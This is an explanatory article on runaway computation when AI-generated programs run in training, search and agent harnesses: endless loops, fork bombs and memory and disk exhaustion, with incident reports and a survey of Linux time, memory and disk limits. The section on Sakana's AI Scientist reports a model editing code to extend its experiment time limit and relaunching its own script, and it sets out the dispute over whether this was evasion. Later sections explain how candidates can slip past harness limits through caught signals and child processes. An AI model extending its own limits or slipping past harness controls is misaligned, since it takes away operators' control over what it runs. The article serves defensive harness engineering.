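# Runaway computation when AI-generated programs are run: endless loops, process explosions and memory exhaustion

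## How generated programs are run, and four ways they exhaust a machine

Runaway computation is the use of far more time, memory, disk space or processes than a task needs. It is an old problem in computing that has become routine in artificial intelligence, because many AI systems now write programs and run them automatically to test them. Some of those programs never stop. Others fill the memory or the disk, or start copies of themselves until the machine can't start any more processes. A programmer usually notices and stops the program. An automated system may run thousands of programs with nobody watching, so other software has to stop the runaway ones. What that software records about a stopped program can affect what the AI system writes next.

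A candidate is a program that a model or another generator writes and a computer runs to test its quality. The harness is the software that starts the candidate, feeds it tests, enforces limits and records the result. A runaway is a candidate that uses far more resources than its task needs, whether or not it would stop by itself.

### From program to score

*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple form of the cycle, in a system that trains models to write less common programming languages such as Lua, Julia and Fortran. The model receives a task in plain words, such as deciding whether a number is non-prime, and answers with text that contains a program. The harness extracts the program, writes it to a file, compiles it if the language requires that, and runs it on each test. A test pairs an input, such as 10, with the output a correct program would print,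 in this case "True". The candidate earns a reward of 1 if every output matches. It earns 0 if any output differs or if the harness stops it for exceeding its time limit (a timeout). Compilation has its own time limit because a Julia program can make the compiler expand macros (code that writes further code) endlessly before the program itself starts to run.

Many harnesses record more than pass or fail. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a method that trains models to use the results of running their code, separates four kinds of error: a wrong answer, an exception (the program crashes), a timeout and running out of memory. Each test gets 1 GB of memory and 10 seconds unless the problem sets other limits.

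Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) use a coarser scheme in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, with four labels: correct, correctness failure (a wrong answer or a crash), resource-limit failure (too much time or memory) and format error (the harness cannot read a program out of the model's answer). They run the tests from the smallest input to the largest and stop at the first failure. A program labelled a resource-limit failure therefore passed every smaller test before running out of time or memory, but it may still have a bug that a later test would have exposed.

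The score often contains less information than the verdict. Agnostics, for example, gives the same score of 0 to an endless loop, a crash and an answer that is off by one.

### Processes and two kinds of time

When the harness runs a candidate, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory and identification number. On Linux, which most harnesses use, an existing process (the parent) creates a new one (the child) by copying itself. According to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, parent and child have separate memory, so writing to one's memory does not change the other's, and the child's CPU time counters start at zero. A candidate can also start children, and those can start their own. By default, a child gets no signal when its parent ends, so a harness that stops only the process it started may leave others running.

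Wall-clock time is the time that passes while a program runs, including any time it spends waiting. CPU time is the time a processor spends executing the program's instructions. The Linux man-pages' *time(7)* (2025) calls these "real time" and "process time", and divides process time into time spent on the program's own code and time that the kernel, the core of the operating system, spends on the program's behalf. The command described in the Linux man-pages' *time(1)* reports wall-clock time and CPU time separately for any program.

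Wall-clock time and CPU time can differ widely in either direction. A program that waits ten seconds for a network reply uses ten seconds of wall-clock time and almost no CPU time. A program that keeps four processors busy for ten seconds, through four child processes, uses about forty seconds of CPU time. On a crowded machine, a candidate that needs five seconds of CPU time may take fifteen seconds by the clock because the processor is also running other programs. A harness with a ten-second wall-clock limit would then record a false timeout, which is a timeout that a busy or faulty machine causes for a program that would normally finish within the limit.

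### Search, training and tool use

AI systems run candidates in three settings, and a runaway does different damage in each.

One is search, in which a model proposes many programs, the harness scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next proposals. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind used this method to find new results on the cap set problem, which concerns sets of points with no three in a line. Their system, FunSearch, discards every program that exceeds its time or memory limit or gives invalid output. It stores the rest in a database and uses them to build new prompts that favour high scorers, while the model stays unchanged. The results took about a million programs, typically with 150 evaluators running, up to 32 of them in parallel on one server.

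AlphaEvolve, a later system of the same kind, also generates new programs from the higher-scoring ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports using it mainly to evolve programs that are themselves search procedures. Such a program may have no natural stopping point and can keep looking for a better answer for as long as it has time. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a typical search repeats the cycle of generating and scoring programs hundreds to thousands of times.

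In reinforcement learning, the verdicts are used to change the model. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of three stages. The model makes attempts at a task, each of which may be a single program or a long series of actions. The training software then turns the results into rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A common method scores each attempt by its group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the average for all attempts at the same task, divided by the spread of those rewards. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues sample 32 attempts per task. If one succeeds and 31 fail, the successful attempt gets a large positive advantage. If all 32 fail, none is better than the average, so the comparison gives the algorithm no basis for adjusting the model.

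Finally, agents run code as a tool while they work. A coding agent issues a command, reads the output, edits a file and issues another command. In the example code in *RL training*, a guide from the cloud company CoreWeave, each command has 30 seconds to finish. If it doesn't, the model can receive a timeout message and try something else. The commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, and its files persist from one command to the next.

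This setting overlaps with training, since developers train agents by letting them work and then testing what they produced. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is done at Amazon. An agent repairs a software project in one sandbox, and when it stops, the trainer extracts the changes, applies them in a separate sandbox and runs the tests that set the reward. The agent's sandbox preserves background processes as well as files, so a runaway from an early command can slow every later step of the same attempt if nothing ends it. In search, by contrast, a runaway that the harness contains loses only one candidate.

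### Four resources, four small mistakes

None of this requires a model that means harm. A missing line is enough, as in this loop, which should add up the numbers from 0 to 9:

```python
i = 0
total = 0
while i < 10:
    total = total + i
```

The program never adds 1 to `i`, so `i` stays at 0, the condition stays true, and the loop repeats forever. It keeps one processor fully busy but uses hardly any memory, so a harness that monitored only memory would not detect it.

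Even without an endless loop, a program can run out of memory when it stores items it could have processed one at a time. Suppose a task asks for the best selection from a set of objects, and the program first builds a list of every possible selection. Ten objects give 1,024 selections and twenty give about a million, so the program passes small tests. Thirty give about a billion. At eight bytes per entry, the list takes up 8 GiB, not counting the selections themselves, which is all the memory of a standard sandbox in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

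The faulty loop above could fill the disk if it also wrote the value of `i` to a log file at every step. Logging is good practice and harmless in a loop that ends, but an endless loop that writes a million 100-byte lines per second produces 3 GB in 30 seconds. Printed text goes to the harness instead, and may exhaust it. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues point out that a candidate program can print tens of gigabytes within 30 seconds, enough to crash a harness that tries to store it all. Their harness keeps a 5 MB buffer and kills any program that overflows it.

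Processes multiply when a program starts itself. For example, a test script that runs every script in its own folder also runs itself. The second copy starts a third, and so on, adding one process at a time while each copy waits for the next to finish. If each copy starts two others instead, the number of new processes doubles with each generation, reaching about a thousand in the tenth and about a million in the twentieth if the machine could hold them. A fork bomb is a program whose processes keep starting more processes until the machine can start no more. Each process may use little memory and CPU time, but their number does damage because Linux caps how many processes can exist. Once a cap is reached, Linux won't create another process, even for other programs under the same cap.

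Experienced programmers make all of these mistakes too, but a model writes many more programs, and more of them are bad. A single Agnostics training run may test 150,000 programs, most of them faulty, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that some time out, use too much memory or print too much. If only one program in a thousand were a runaway, the run would include 150. Containers, the lightweight sandboxes in which the programs run, sometimes crash, and the system has to replace them automatically.

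### Many candidates on one machine

Industrial systems are much larger. Yan and colleagues count 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, with up to 11,858 existing at once. Huang and colleagues report that one installation of about 160 machines at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, serves about 3 million sandboxes a day and has held more than 380,000 at once. A single job may request 32,000 sandboxes, and one machine has run 3,200 containers.

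Such crowding works because most sandboxes are idle most of the time, while the model generates its next action. About nine in ten of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, so the platform can allocate far more capacity than it has. An endless loop undermines this arrangement because it uses all the processor time it can get. Huang and colleagues list resource exhaustion by agents among the dangers to other work on the same machine. The effect on that work depends on the resource. A shortage of processor time slows other processes, a full disk makes their writes fail, and a full process table prevents new processes from starting. When memory runs out, the operating system may kill a process that did not cause the shortage.

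Even ordinary load distorts measurements of a program's speed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran unchanged programs on the same tests, on machines also busy with training work, and ranked their speed against a fixed set of human solutions. The ranking moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. The original tests in their collection take less than a tenth of a second on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second can decide a comparison. The researchers moved the programs to a separate cluster that isolates each run. The interference came from training software, not runaway programs, and speed rankings are easier to disturb than a pass-or-fail test with a generous limit. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect between sandboxes. Work on the other half of a shared processor core lengthened the response time of time-sensitive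 tasks by 45.2%, and special scheduling rules cut that increase to 17.3%.

Verdicts also depend on conditions other than load. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference solutions under different conditions, and 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic.

In reinforcement learning, a false timeout gives a correct attempt a reward of 0, so training discourages it. It also lowers the average reward of the group, which makes the other attempts at that task look better than they were.

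### Slow programs and endless ones

A timeout shows only that a program had not finished by a certain moment. In an example from Gehring and colleagues, the task gives two whole numbers as the ends of a range and asks for the largest remainder that one number in the range can leave when divided by another. The model's second try goes through every possible divisor. For a range from 1 to 999,999,999, that means almost a billion steps, and the program would need about two minutes. The harness stops it and returns the message "Execution took too long", as it would for the loop whose counter never changes. On its third try, the model works out the best divisor directly, and the program finishes at once.

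No general method can determine beforehand which programs will never end, so harnesses use a time limit and accept some errors. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce these errors by setting the limit at three times the running time of a known solution, but never below 10 seconds or above 30. The lower bound protects correct programs that are somewhat slow, and the upper bound keeps the harness from waiting too long for programs that are unlikely to finish. The two-minute program would also fail under this rule.

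The share of stopped programs that are merely slow depends on the tasks and the model. Zheng and colleagues gave programs that had failed by hitting a resource limit a hundred times the original time, and between 16% and 40% passed every test. The rest included programs with hidden bugs and programs that still had not finished, some of which might have finished with more time.

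## Incident reports from research systems and coding agents

Several published accounts of runaway computation are detailed enough to show what ran, which resource ran out, which limit was missing and how the incident ended. In some, a model wrote the faulty program. In others, the fault was in the software around the model, such as the desktop application that starts a coding agent.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

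The best-known cases come from the AI Scientist, a system for automated machine-learning research that Sakana AI announced in 2024. A language model proposes an idea and edits a script that trains a small neural network. The harness runs the script, and the model then writes a paper about the results. The system generated hundreds of papers in a week, largely on one server with eight graphics processors, according to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced it.

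In one run, the model added a line to the experiment script that started the script again. Each copy started another, and the number of Python processes kept growing until a person intervened. The researchers had set time limits on experiments, but the paper mentions no cap on the number of processes and describes the system's sandboxing as "minimal". A time limit may not end the chain, because stopping the first script does not by default stop the copies.

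*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, gives a later account that differs in two details. It quotes the developers as saying that the script called itself endlessly and crashed, and that the code ran in "a controlled sandbox". The 2024 paper deserves more weight on both points, since the developers wrote it closer to the events and had no reason to understate their precautions. Both endings could be true if some copies began to fail before anyone stopped the rest. Dharna and colleagues also identify the added line as a call to `os.system`, a Python function that runs a shell command and waits for it to finish. If each copy made that call once, the number of processes grew by one at a time, as it does when a test script runs itself, instead of doubling.

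In another run, the model changed the training code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network from which training can resume, after every update step. The files took up nearly a terabyte. The paper doesn't give the size of each file, but 10,000 checkpoints of 100 MB each would be enough. The run lacked a storage limit, and a time limit is a poor substitute because a script can finish on time and still leave all its files behind. The paper doesn't say how the run ended. It recommends containers, restricted internet access and storage limits for anyone who uses the system, but it doesn't mention a cap on processes, which would have contained the relaunching script.

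In some runs that exceeded the time limit, the model also edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature two years later, does not mention these incidents in its main text. It reports a limit of 7,200 seconds (two hours) for each experiment in the original system. A newer version, which explores many variants of an experiment in parallel, limits each variant to one hour.

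### The dispute over evasion

The developers treated the edited time limit as a safety issue. *The AI Scientist* describes the edit as bypassing constraints that the experimenter had imposed, and the developers later told Dharna and colleagues that the system had tried "sneaky ways" to run code for longer. On this reading, the model worked around a restriction, and a more capable system might work around more important ones.

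Critics who had read the released code offered a more ordinary explanation in online discussion. The developers ask the model to edit the experiment script. In the released version, the time limit is in the harness, a separate file that the model cannot change. But the screenshot that Sakana published shows an edit to the experiment script, and an earlier version of that script apparently contained its own time check. If so, the model changed a line in the file it had been told to edit. The released instructions don't mention the time limit or forbid changing it, and there was no sandbox.

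The critics gave a similar explanation for the relaunching script. The instructions state that a command will run after each change but don't make clear that the harness will run it. The model may have concluded that its own script had to run it.

The critics acknowledged a gap in this explanation. The screenshots match none of the released logs, so nobody outside the project can check exactly what instructions the model had in those runs. Still, the developers have not pointed to a rule that the model broke, and another detail in their paper favours the ordinary explanation, that a model trying to get an experiment working treats an expired time limit as one more error to fix. The developers had forgotten to create an output folder in one of their templates. In every run that went on to produce a paper, the model caught the resulting error and fixed it, which the developers counted among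 the benefits of having few guardrails.

A system that treats every limit as a bug will remove limits that people need, whatever it understands about them. A limit inside the file that the model edits is unreliable whatever the model's intent, so the harness should enforce the limit and the instructions should state it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in a longer version of the Nature paper, print the instructions for the newer system, which do tell the model how long its code may run.

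Other research agents have since put more of the limits where the model can't change them. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that runs each experiment in its own container, with 8 GB of memory and a default time limit of five to ten minutes. Before running a script, the system searches the text for forbidden calls, including `os.system`, so it would have rejected the AI Scientist's script that relaunched itself. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a sandbox that limits memory, processes and wall-clock time, and lets the program write to only one folder. The sandbox starts before the program imports any modules, because importing a module also runs code.

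### Two agents for security tasks

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve cryptography puzzles. Each puzzle encrypts a short text with a flawed scheme, and the model can run Python code up to four times per attempt to recover the text. A server runs the code and keeps the variables in memory between calls. In one case, the model wrote a program to put every possible six-character ASCII string into a list. The server ran it without any check, memory ran out, and the container crashed.

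ASCII has 95 printable characters, so that list would have 95<sup>6</sup> = 735,091,890,625 entries. A Python list needs 8 bytes per entry to record where each string is, which comes to 5.9 TB. The strings themselves take roughly 50 bytes each, adding about 37 TB.

The program had no memory limit, and a time limit might not have helped. If it made ten million strings a second, it would need about 20 hours to finish the list but would fill 8 GiB in about 15 seconds, well within the 30 seconds that CoreWeave's example code allows for a command. A program that tested the strings one at a time would have used almost no memory and would have hit the time limit instead.

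Muzsai and colleagues saw similar crashes when they compared untrained models on the same puzzles. Hints often led smaller models to try brute force, and their scripts listed huge numbers of possible solutions or did needless calculations until memory ran out. This happened even with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and needs no search. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 tended to use the same hints to write efficient programs. The researchers recommend time limits, memory limits and a list of permitted instructions for any server that runs a model's code.

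In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested models small enough to run on a single graphics card. The agent receives a program's source code and a description of a security flaw, and has to construct an input that crashes the program. During an early trial, the smallest model got stuck in a loop and used up all the disk space it could write to. The researchers don't specify whether one command looped or the model kept issuing new ones. In response, they made most of the file system read-only and capped two temporary folders at 8 GB and 2 GB. The task folder stayed writable, and the paper gives no cap for it.

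The main experiment, with 360 runs, produced runaways that these caps could not stop. In one run, a model submitted 243 different inputs for the same flaw. All of them began with the same wrong byte, so the target program rejected each one before reaching the faulty code. From the 18th input onward, the model's written reasoning repeated word for word. Each input was harmless by itself, but the researchers had set no limit on the number of submissions, so the run continued until it reached the overall two-hour limit.

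Other runs stalled on a single command. One task included a working copy of the target program that the agent could run, and some inputs made the program hang. The Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters set its own time limit on 20 of these commands. Eleven hit the limit, and the model continued its search. A compressed version of the same model set no such limits. In two of its three runs, the first input that made the program hang blocked the agent until the harness ended the run, after 756 and 696 seconds. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that compression weakens precautions like these time limits before it weakens reasoning about the flaw, but three runs per version are too few to establish that. Uncompressed models also stalled. Of the 17 runs that the harness terminated, 11 ended during a call to this program, across seven of the twelve model versions in the study.

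### Faults in the surrounding software

Coding agents depend on ordinary software that starts processes, tracks them and reads project files. Faults in that software can exhaust a machine's resources in the same ways, even if the model's code is correct.

A user's post on OpenAI's forum, titled *Bug Report*, describes a problem with the ChatGPT application for Mac, which starts helper processes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When a helper finishes, the application has to collect its exit status (reaping), or the dead process stays in the process table. The application evidently failed to do this. When the user took a snapshot, it had 4,913 child processes, of which 4,901 were dead. The user's account had 5,331 processes in total, against a limit of 5,333, and terminals, editors and build tools could no longer start new processes.

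The operating system had a limit, but the application shared it with everything else the user was running. Nothing cleaned up the dead processes while the application ran, and the application had no separate limit. Dead processes use almost no processor time or memory, so a monitor for those resources would have shown nothing unusual. When the user killed the application, the operating system cleared the dead entries at once. The snapshot is good evidence for the number of dead processes but weaker evidence for their origin, because it doesn't name the programs that left them. The user inferred the link to Codex from the few helpers still running.

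*Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, a blog post by a user of Anthropic's coding agent, describes a similar collapse with a different cause. Claude Code tracks its child processes with `pgrep`, a standard tool that can list the children of a given process. The user's Mac had an outdated copy of `pgrep`, left over from an older computer, that listed every process on the machine instead of only the children. If Claude Code then ran `pgrep` again for each process listed, the roughly 540 processes that the user normally had would lead to about 540 calls in the first round and 290,000 in the second.

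Thousands of dead processes piled up until the machine reached its process limit and the user could not open a terminal window or a browser tab. Killing Claude Code brought the count back to normal. The user wrote a small script that starts Claude Code with a lower process limit, 1,000 by default, which kept the machine usable the next time and let the user find the cause. Removing the old `pgrep` then appeared to solve the problem. The user didn't inspect Claude Code's source, so the repeated calls to `pgrep` remain a conjecture, although another project, PM2, had reported the same behaviour with the same faulty tool.

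User-added settings can also start a chain like this. Some coding agents support start-up hooks, which are commands that run whenever a session opens. If a hook opened two more sessions, the number of new sessions would double with every round.

The third report, *Cursor Git automation possibly fork-bombing my system*, is about memory, despite its title. In it, a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, describes what followed a code change that contained the word "yes". The editor automatically looks up pieces of text in the project's version history, and it inserted the word, apparently with the backquotes around it, into a shell command. A shell runs text between backquotes as a command, and `yes` is a standard program that prints the letter "y" forever. The shell tried to store all of that output to insert it into the original command.

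The machine ran out of memory, and did so again after the user reinstalled the editor in a different version. The user had not deliberately tried to reproduce the fault. The user's process listing shows a single shell process using about 180 GiB of memory, 71% of the machine's total, after five minutes of processor time, and no multiplying processes that could account for the damage. A time or memory limit on the lookup would have contained the fault, since a normal lookup takes a moment and returns a few lines.

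### What incident reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The container that crashed on the list of strings proves that a model in training can write a program that needs terabytes of memory, and that a server without a memory limit will run it. The reports are also good evidence of how each failure happened, especially where they include a process listing or the edited code. This matters for prevention because a memory cap on generated programs would not have helped the Mac user whose ChatGPT application left dead processes behind.

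These reports don't show how often runaways occur, because none gives the number of runaways as a share of all programs run. *The AI Scientist* comes closest. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of the templates, 47 ideas passed a novelty check and 25 of those got through their experiments. But the paper doesn't break down the other 22 by cause, so it is unclear how many, if any, involved runaways. Muzsai and colleagues report that the share of code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56% during training, but their error figure combines memory crashes with every other kind of mistake. In the vulnerability study, the disk filled up during a preliminary run, which was not among the 360 runs that the researchers analysed.

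Selective reporting biases the apparent frequency of runaway programs in both directions. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, and users write posts when their machines stop working. But when a harness has good limits, a runaway program is only logged as a timeout, and nobody writes an incident report about it. Measuring how often runaways occur requires complete logs that include these timeouts.

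It's also unclear from the reports whether better models cause fewer runaways. The two security studies included small models, and Muzsai and colleagues found larger ones more efficient. But the hanging program in the vulnerability study stopped more than half of the model versions, and the faults in the desktop software would have occurred with any model.

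## Limits on time, memory and disk: what each one catches and misses

On Linux, a limit can be set inside the candidate's process, in the kernel's settings for a single process, or in a control group (cgroup), a kernel feature that counts and limits the combined resources of a set of processes. Where the limit is set matters as much as its size. A ten-second timer inside the candidate's process may not stop a program that catches every error, and a limit of 1 GB per process lets a program with three child processes use 4 GB in total.

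### Time

The simplest time limit is a timer inside the program. A Python program can ask the operating system to send it a signal, a short message that interrupts a process, after a set number of seconds. The harness sets this timer and installs a handler, a function that raises an error when the signal arrives. It then runs the candidate's code in the same process. If the time runs out, the error interrupts the code, and the harness catches the error and records a timeout. This works for an ordinary endless loop.

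A timer that relies on a Python signal handler can fail when the program is busy inside a built-in operation. According to the documentation of Python's *signal* module, Python only sets a flag when the signal arrives, and runs the handler when it reaches the program's next instruction. Many built-in operations are written in C, and a long one can delay that next instruction for any length of time. For example, `sum(range(10**12))` adds up a trillion numbers inside one built-in function, which takes hours. A ten-second timer would take effect only after the sum was complete.

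The handler's error can also disappear. Python raises it in the main thread, wherever the program happens to be, so code that catches errors there can catch this one too. A model might write a catch-all so that one bad step doesn't end a long search:

```python
while True:
    try:
        improve_answer()
    except:
        pass
```

If the timer runs out during `improve_answer`, the `except` line catches the timeout error, `pass` discards it, and the loop continues. Python's `alarm` timer fires only once, so nothing interrupts the program again. A process can have only one alarm at a time, so a candidate that sets its own 60-second alarm accidentally cancels the harness's ten-second one. Only the main thread can install a handler, so a harness that tests candidates in several threads of one process can't use this method.

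The kernel can limit a process's CPU time without help from the program. The Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* page describes a soft limit and a hard limit. At the soft limit, the kernel sends a signal that ends the program unless it catches the signal. The kernel repeats the signal every second until the hard limit, then sends SIGKILL, which no program can catch, block or ignore. These limits stop both the trillion-number sum and the search loop with the catch-all.

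A CPU limit misses programs that wait. A candidate that sleeps, waits for input that never comes, or has two threads waiting for each other uses almost no CPU time and can stay on the machine for days. Child processes can also get around the limit, because each child inherits it but starts with its CPU time at zero. With a limit of 10 seconds, a candidate with eight children can use 90 seconds in total, and one that hands its work to a new child every nine seconds can run forever. Threads in one process share the same allowance, so four busy threads reach a 10-second limit after two and a half seconds by the clock. The Linux manual warns that Linux reports no error when setting the CPU limit fails, so a careful harness reads the value back.

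A wall-clock limit enforced from outside catches programs that wait. The harness starts the candidate in a separate process and sends SIGKILL when the time is up, whatever the program is doing. In *Reliable benchmarking*, Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2017) warn against using the system clock, which can jump when the machine corrects its time, and recommend a clock that only runs forward at a constant rate. If the system clock jumped ahead by ten seconds, every running candidate with a ten-second limit would time out at once.

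A wall-clock limit can still cause false timeouts on a crowded machine, and it doesn't restrict how much of the machine's resources a candidate uses while it runs. On a machine with 64 cores, a program with 64 busy processes can use 640 seconds of CPU time in ten seconds.

Using both a CPU-time limit and a wall-clock limit therefore makes sense. The kernel totals the CPU time used by each control group, including by processes that have ended. A harness can read this total and kill the group when the total passes the CPU limit. It can also set a longer wall-clock limit to stop programs that wait.

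Some judging systems count instructions instead of seconds. Most processors can count the instructions they execute, and some runtimes for WebAssembly, a portable program format, can stop a program after a fixed number of instructions. On a processor that executes two billion instructions per second, a limit of 20 billion corresponds to ten seconds. The count barely changes when the machine is busy, so verdicts are more repeatable. But a sleeping program executes no instructions, so the harness still needs a wall-clock limit. Some instructions also take much longer than others. Fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers, so programs with equal counts can have very different running times. Many virtual machines also hide the processor's counters from the software inside them.

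### Memory

When a program on Linux reserves a range of addresses, the kernel assigns physical memory to each part of the range only when the program first writes there. The reserved ranges together make up the program's address space, which can be much larger than the physical memory it uses.

The usual per-process memory limit, set with the shell command `ulimit -v`, applies to the address space. The kernel refuses any request that would exceed the limit, and the program receives an error. In Python this is usually a `MemoryError` with the line where it occurred, which helps a model that reads the output and tries again. The program can also catch the error and carry on.

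This limit is too strict for programs that reserve a lot of memory but use little of it. A Java virtual machine normally lets its main memory area grow to a quarter of the machine's memory, and reserves the addresses for it at the start, which means 16 GB on a 64 GB machine. Under a 1 GB limit, Java fails before it runs any of the candidate's code, unless the harness tells it to use a smaller area. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors in C and C++ programs, reserves more than 16 terabytes. A limit high enough for such programs would no longer stop a program that actually used that much memory.

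The same limit is too loose for programs that start child processes, since each process gets the full amount. Wendler, Beyer and Löwe (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking*, a set of conference slides that updates the earlier paper, give the example of a program under a 1 GiB limit whose subprocesses may each use another 1 GiB. The other per-process limits don't help. One covers the data segment, which includes the heap (where programs store most of their data) but not the stack (where they keep track of function calls). Another covers resident memory, the part currently in RAM, but according to the Linux manual it has had no effect since Linux 2.4.30.

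Some harnesses instead measure the total memory of all the candidate's processes at intervals and kill them if it is too high. Beyer and colleagues explain that this is unreliable because the check can miss a short peak, a child process can end before the harness reads its memory use, and memory that several processes share is counted more than once. Checking more often makes missed peaks less likely but slows the candidate down. A program that fills 2 GB per second can reach a 1 GB limit half a second after a check.

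A control group counts the physical memory of all its processes together, and counts shared memory only once. Each new child process automatically joins its parent's group. Reserved memory doesn't count until a process uses it, so Java can start normally. When the group reaches its limit, the kernel first tries to free memory, for example by dropping cached copies of files. If that isn't enough, it kills a process in the group, normally the one using the most memory.

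If the candidate has only one process, an out-of-memory kill ends the program, but the harness still has to identify the cause because the kernel uses SIGKILL, the same signal the harness uses for a timeout. The harness can distinguish the two by reading the group's count of out-of-memory kills.

Candidates that run several processes are harder to handle. Suppose a Python program divides its work among a pool of worker processes and the kernel kills one for using too much memory. Python's standard pool starts a new worker but doesn't repeat the lost task, so the main program can wait forever for the result. The harness eventually stops the program and may record a timeout instead of a memory failure. Other programs restart each killed process and run out of memory again. Linux has an optional setting that prevents both outcomes by making the kernel kill all the processes in the group together.

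The harness should be in a different group from the candidate. If they share one and the harness is the largest process in it, the kernel may kill the harness instead of the candidate. If the candidate has no memory limit, the kernel acts only when the whole machine runs out of memory, and then it chooses among nearly all the processes on the machine. It might kill a database or a training program and leave a candidate with a thousand small processes running.

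Swap, the disk space that Linux uses as an overflow for memory, needs its own limit. Otherwise a candidate that reaches its memory limit can keep running by using swap, but so slowly that it times out.

Control groups can miss some memory too. The Linux kernel's *Control Group v2* documentation notes that the memory count includes huge pages, which are large blocks from a separate pool, only if a particular option is on. Few ordinary candidates use huge pages. Memory on graphics processors is a bigger gap for machine-learning experiments, because a limit on ordinary memory doesn't cover it. Beyer and colleagues' method excludes programs that use graphics processors.

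### Disk space and printed output

Linux's per-process limit on file size applies to each file separately. If a program tries to extend a file beyond the limit, the kernel sends a signal that ends the program by default. A program that catches the signal gets an error instead and can go on to create another file. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox with a limit of 64 MB per file. A thousand files of that size would take up 64 GB. The AI Scientist's checkpoints could have stayed within such a limit if each file was small enough.

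A harness can cap the total by giving each candidate a file system of fixed size or a disk quota. The sandbox that Fu and colleagues describe makes the system's folders read-only, including the one for temporary files, and leaves the working folder writable. This protects the rest of the disk from stray files, but a program can still put many files into the working folder and, if that folder is on a shared disk, fill the disk for everyone. Many file systems can hold only a fixed number of files, so even empty files can use up the limit. Control groups can slow a program's disk traffic, but they don't cap the space its files take up.

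Some harnesses keep temporary files in memory, on a RAM disk, which is fast and easy to clear. In 2017, Beyer and colleagues advised against this because neither the memory measurement nor the memory limit included files on a RAM disk. According to the 2026 slides, temporary files now stay in memory by default and count towards the limit of the run that writes them.

When a program writes its files to a RAM disk, runaway disk use becomes runaway memory use. An endless loop that logs 100 MB per second would reach a 1 GB memory limit after about ten seconds, and the kernel would kill it, even though its variables take up almost no memory. Killing the program doesn't delete the files, so the harness also has to remove the RAM disk to get the memory back.

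Printed output usually reaches the harness through a pipe, a kernel buffer that holds 64 KB by default. If the harness keeps everything it reads from the pipe, the text accumulates in the harness's own memory, where the candidate's limits don't apply. The candidate may use only a few megabytes while the harness's memory use grows until the kernel kills the harness, and any results it hadn't saved are lost.

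A harness that reads output only after the candidate finishes can deadlock. Once the pipe is full, the kernel pauses the candidate until the harness reads some of the output, but the harness is waiting for the candidate to finish. A correct program that prints 100 KB then times out. The harness can prevent both this deadlock and unlimited output by reading continuously and stopping the candidate when its output reaches a cap, as Agnostics does at 5 MB. It can also send the output to a file, where the file-size limit applies.

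### BenchExec and the case for control groups

Beyer, Löwe and Wendler built BenchExec, a tool that runs programs under limits and measures what they use, for competitions between automatic provers and program verifiers. These competitions have to be strict about resources. The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), for example, allowed each run 15 minutes of CPU time and 15 GB of memory, and a result counted only if the program stayed within both. The paper sets out six requirements for reliable measurement:

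1. Measure and limit CPU time, wall-clock time and memory accurately, including the use by all child processes.
2. End every process of a run reliably.
3. Choose which processor cores each run gets, so that runs share as little hardware as possible.
4. On machines with several processors, give each run memory attached to its own processor, because other memory is slower.
5. Avoid swapping.
6. Isolate runs from each other's files and signals.

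The common tools fail the first requirement. The `time` command includes a child's CPU time only if the child has ended and its parent has collected its exit status. A verifier often starts a separate solver, gets an answer from it, kills it and exits without collecting its status, so the solver's CPU time is left out of the total. This happened at SV-COMP in 2013 with an entry that ran several methods. The first measurements were far too low, and the organisers noticed only by chance. They had to have the program patched and rerun its benchmarks.

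The same error could affect a harness that rewards fast programs. A program that did most of its work in child processes would appear faster than one that did the same work in its own process.

Other tools fail because the measured program can change their settings. Linux lets a harness assign a process to particular cores, but with the usual command the process can later switch to others. A harness can also put a candidate's processes into a process group so that one signal reaches them all, but any of them can move to another group. Fixed process names cause conflicts between parallel runs. The 2026 slides quote the start script of a verifier that cleans up by killing every process called `z3`, the name of a popular solver. If two runs are active, the first to finish kills the other's solver.

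Beyer and colleagues conclude that, on Linux, only control groups together with namespaces can meet all six requirements. A namespace gives a set of processes its own view of the system, with separate files, process numbers and network connections. The main advantage of control groups is that the kernel keeps track of which processes belong to the group. If a harness lists a candidate's processes itself, a new one can start before the harness acts on the list. With a control group, the kernel adds each new process to the group before that process runs its first instruction. The 2026 slides include the advice "Don't use time, ulimit etc." and describe control groups as the only way on Linux to handle several processes without such races.

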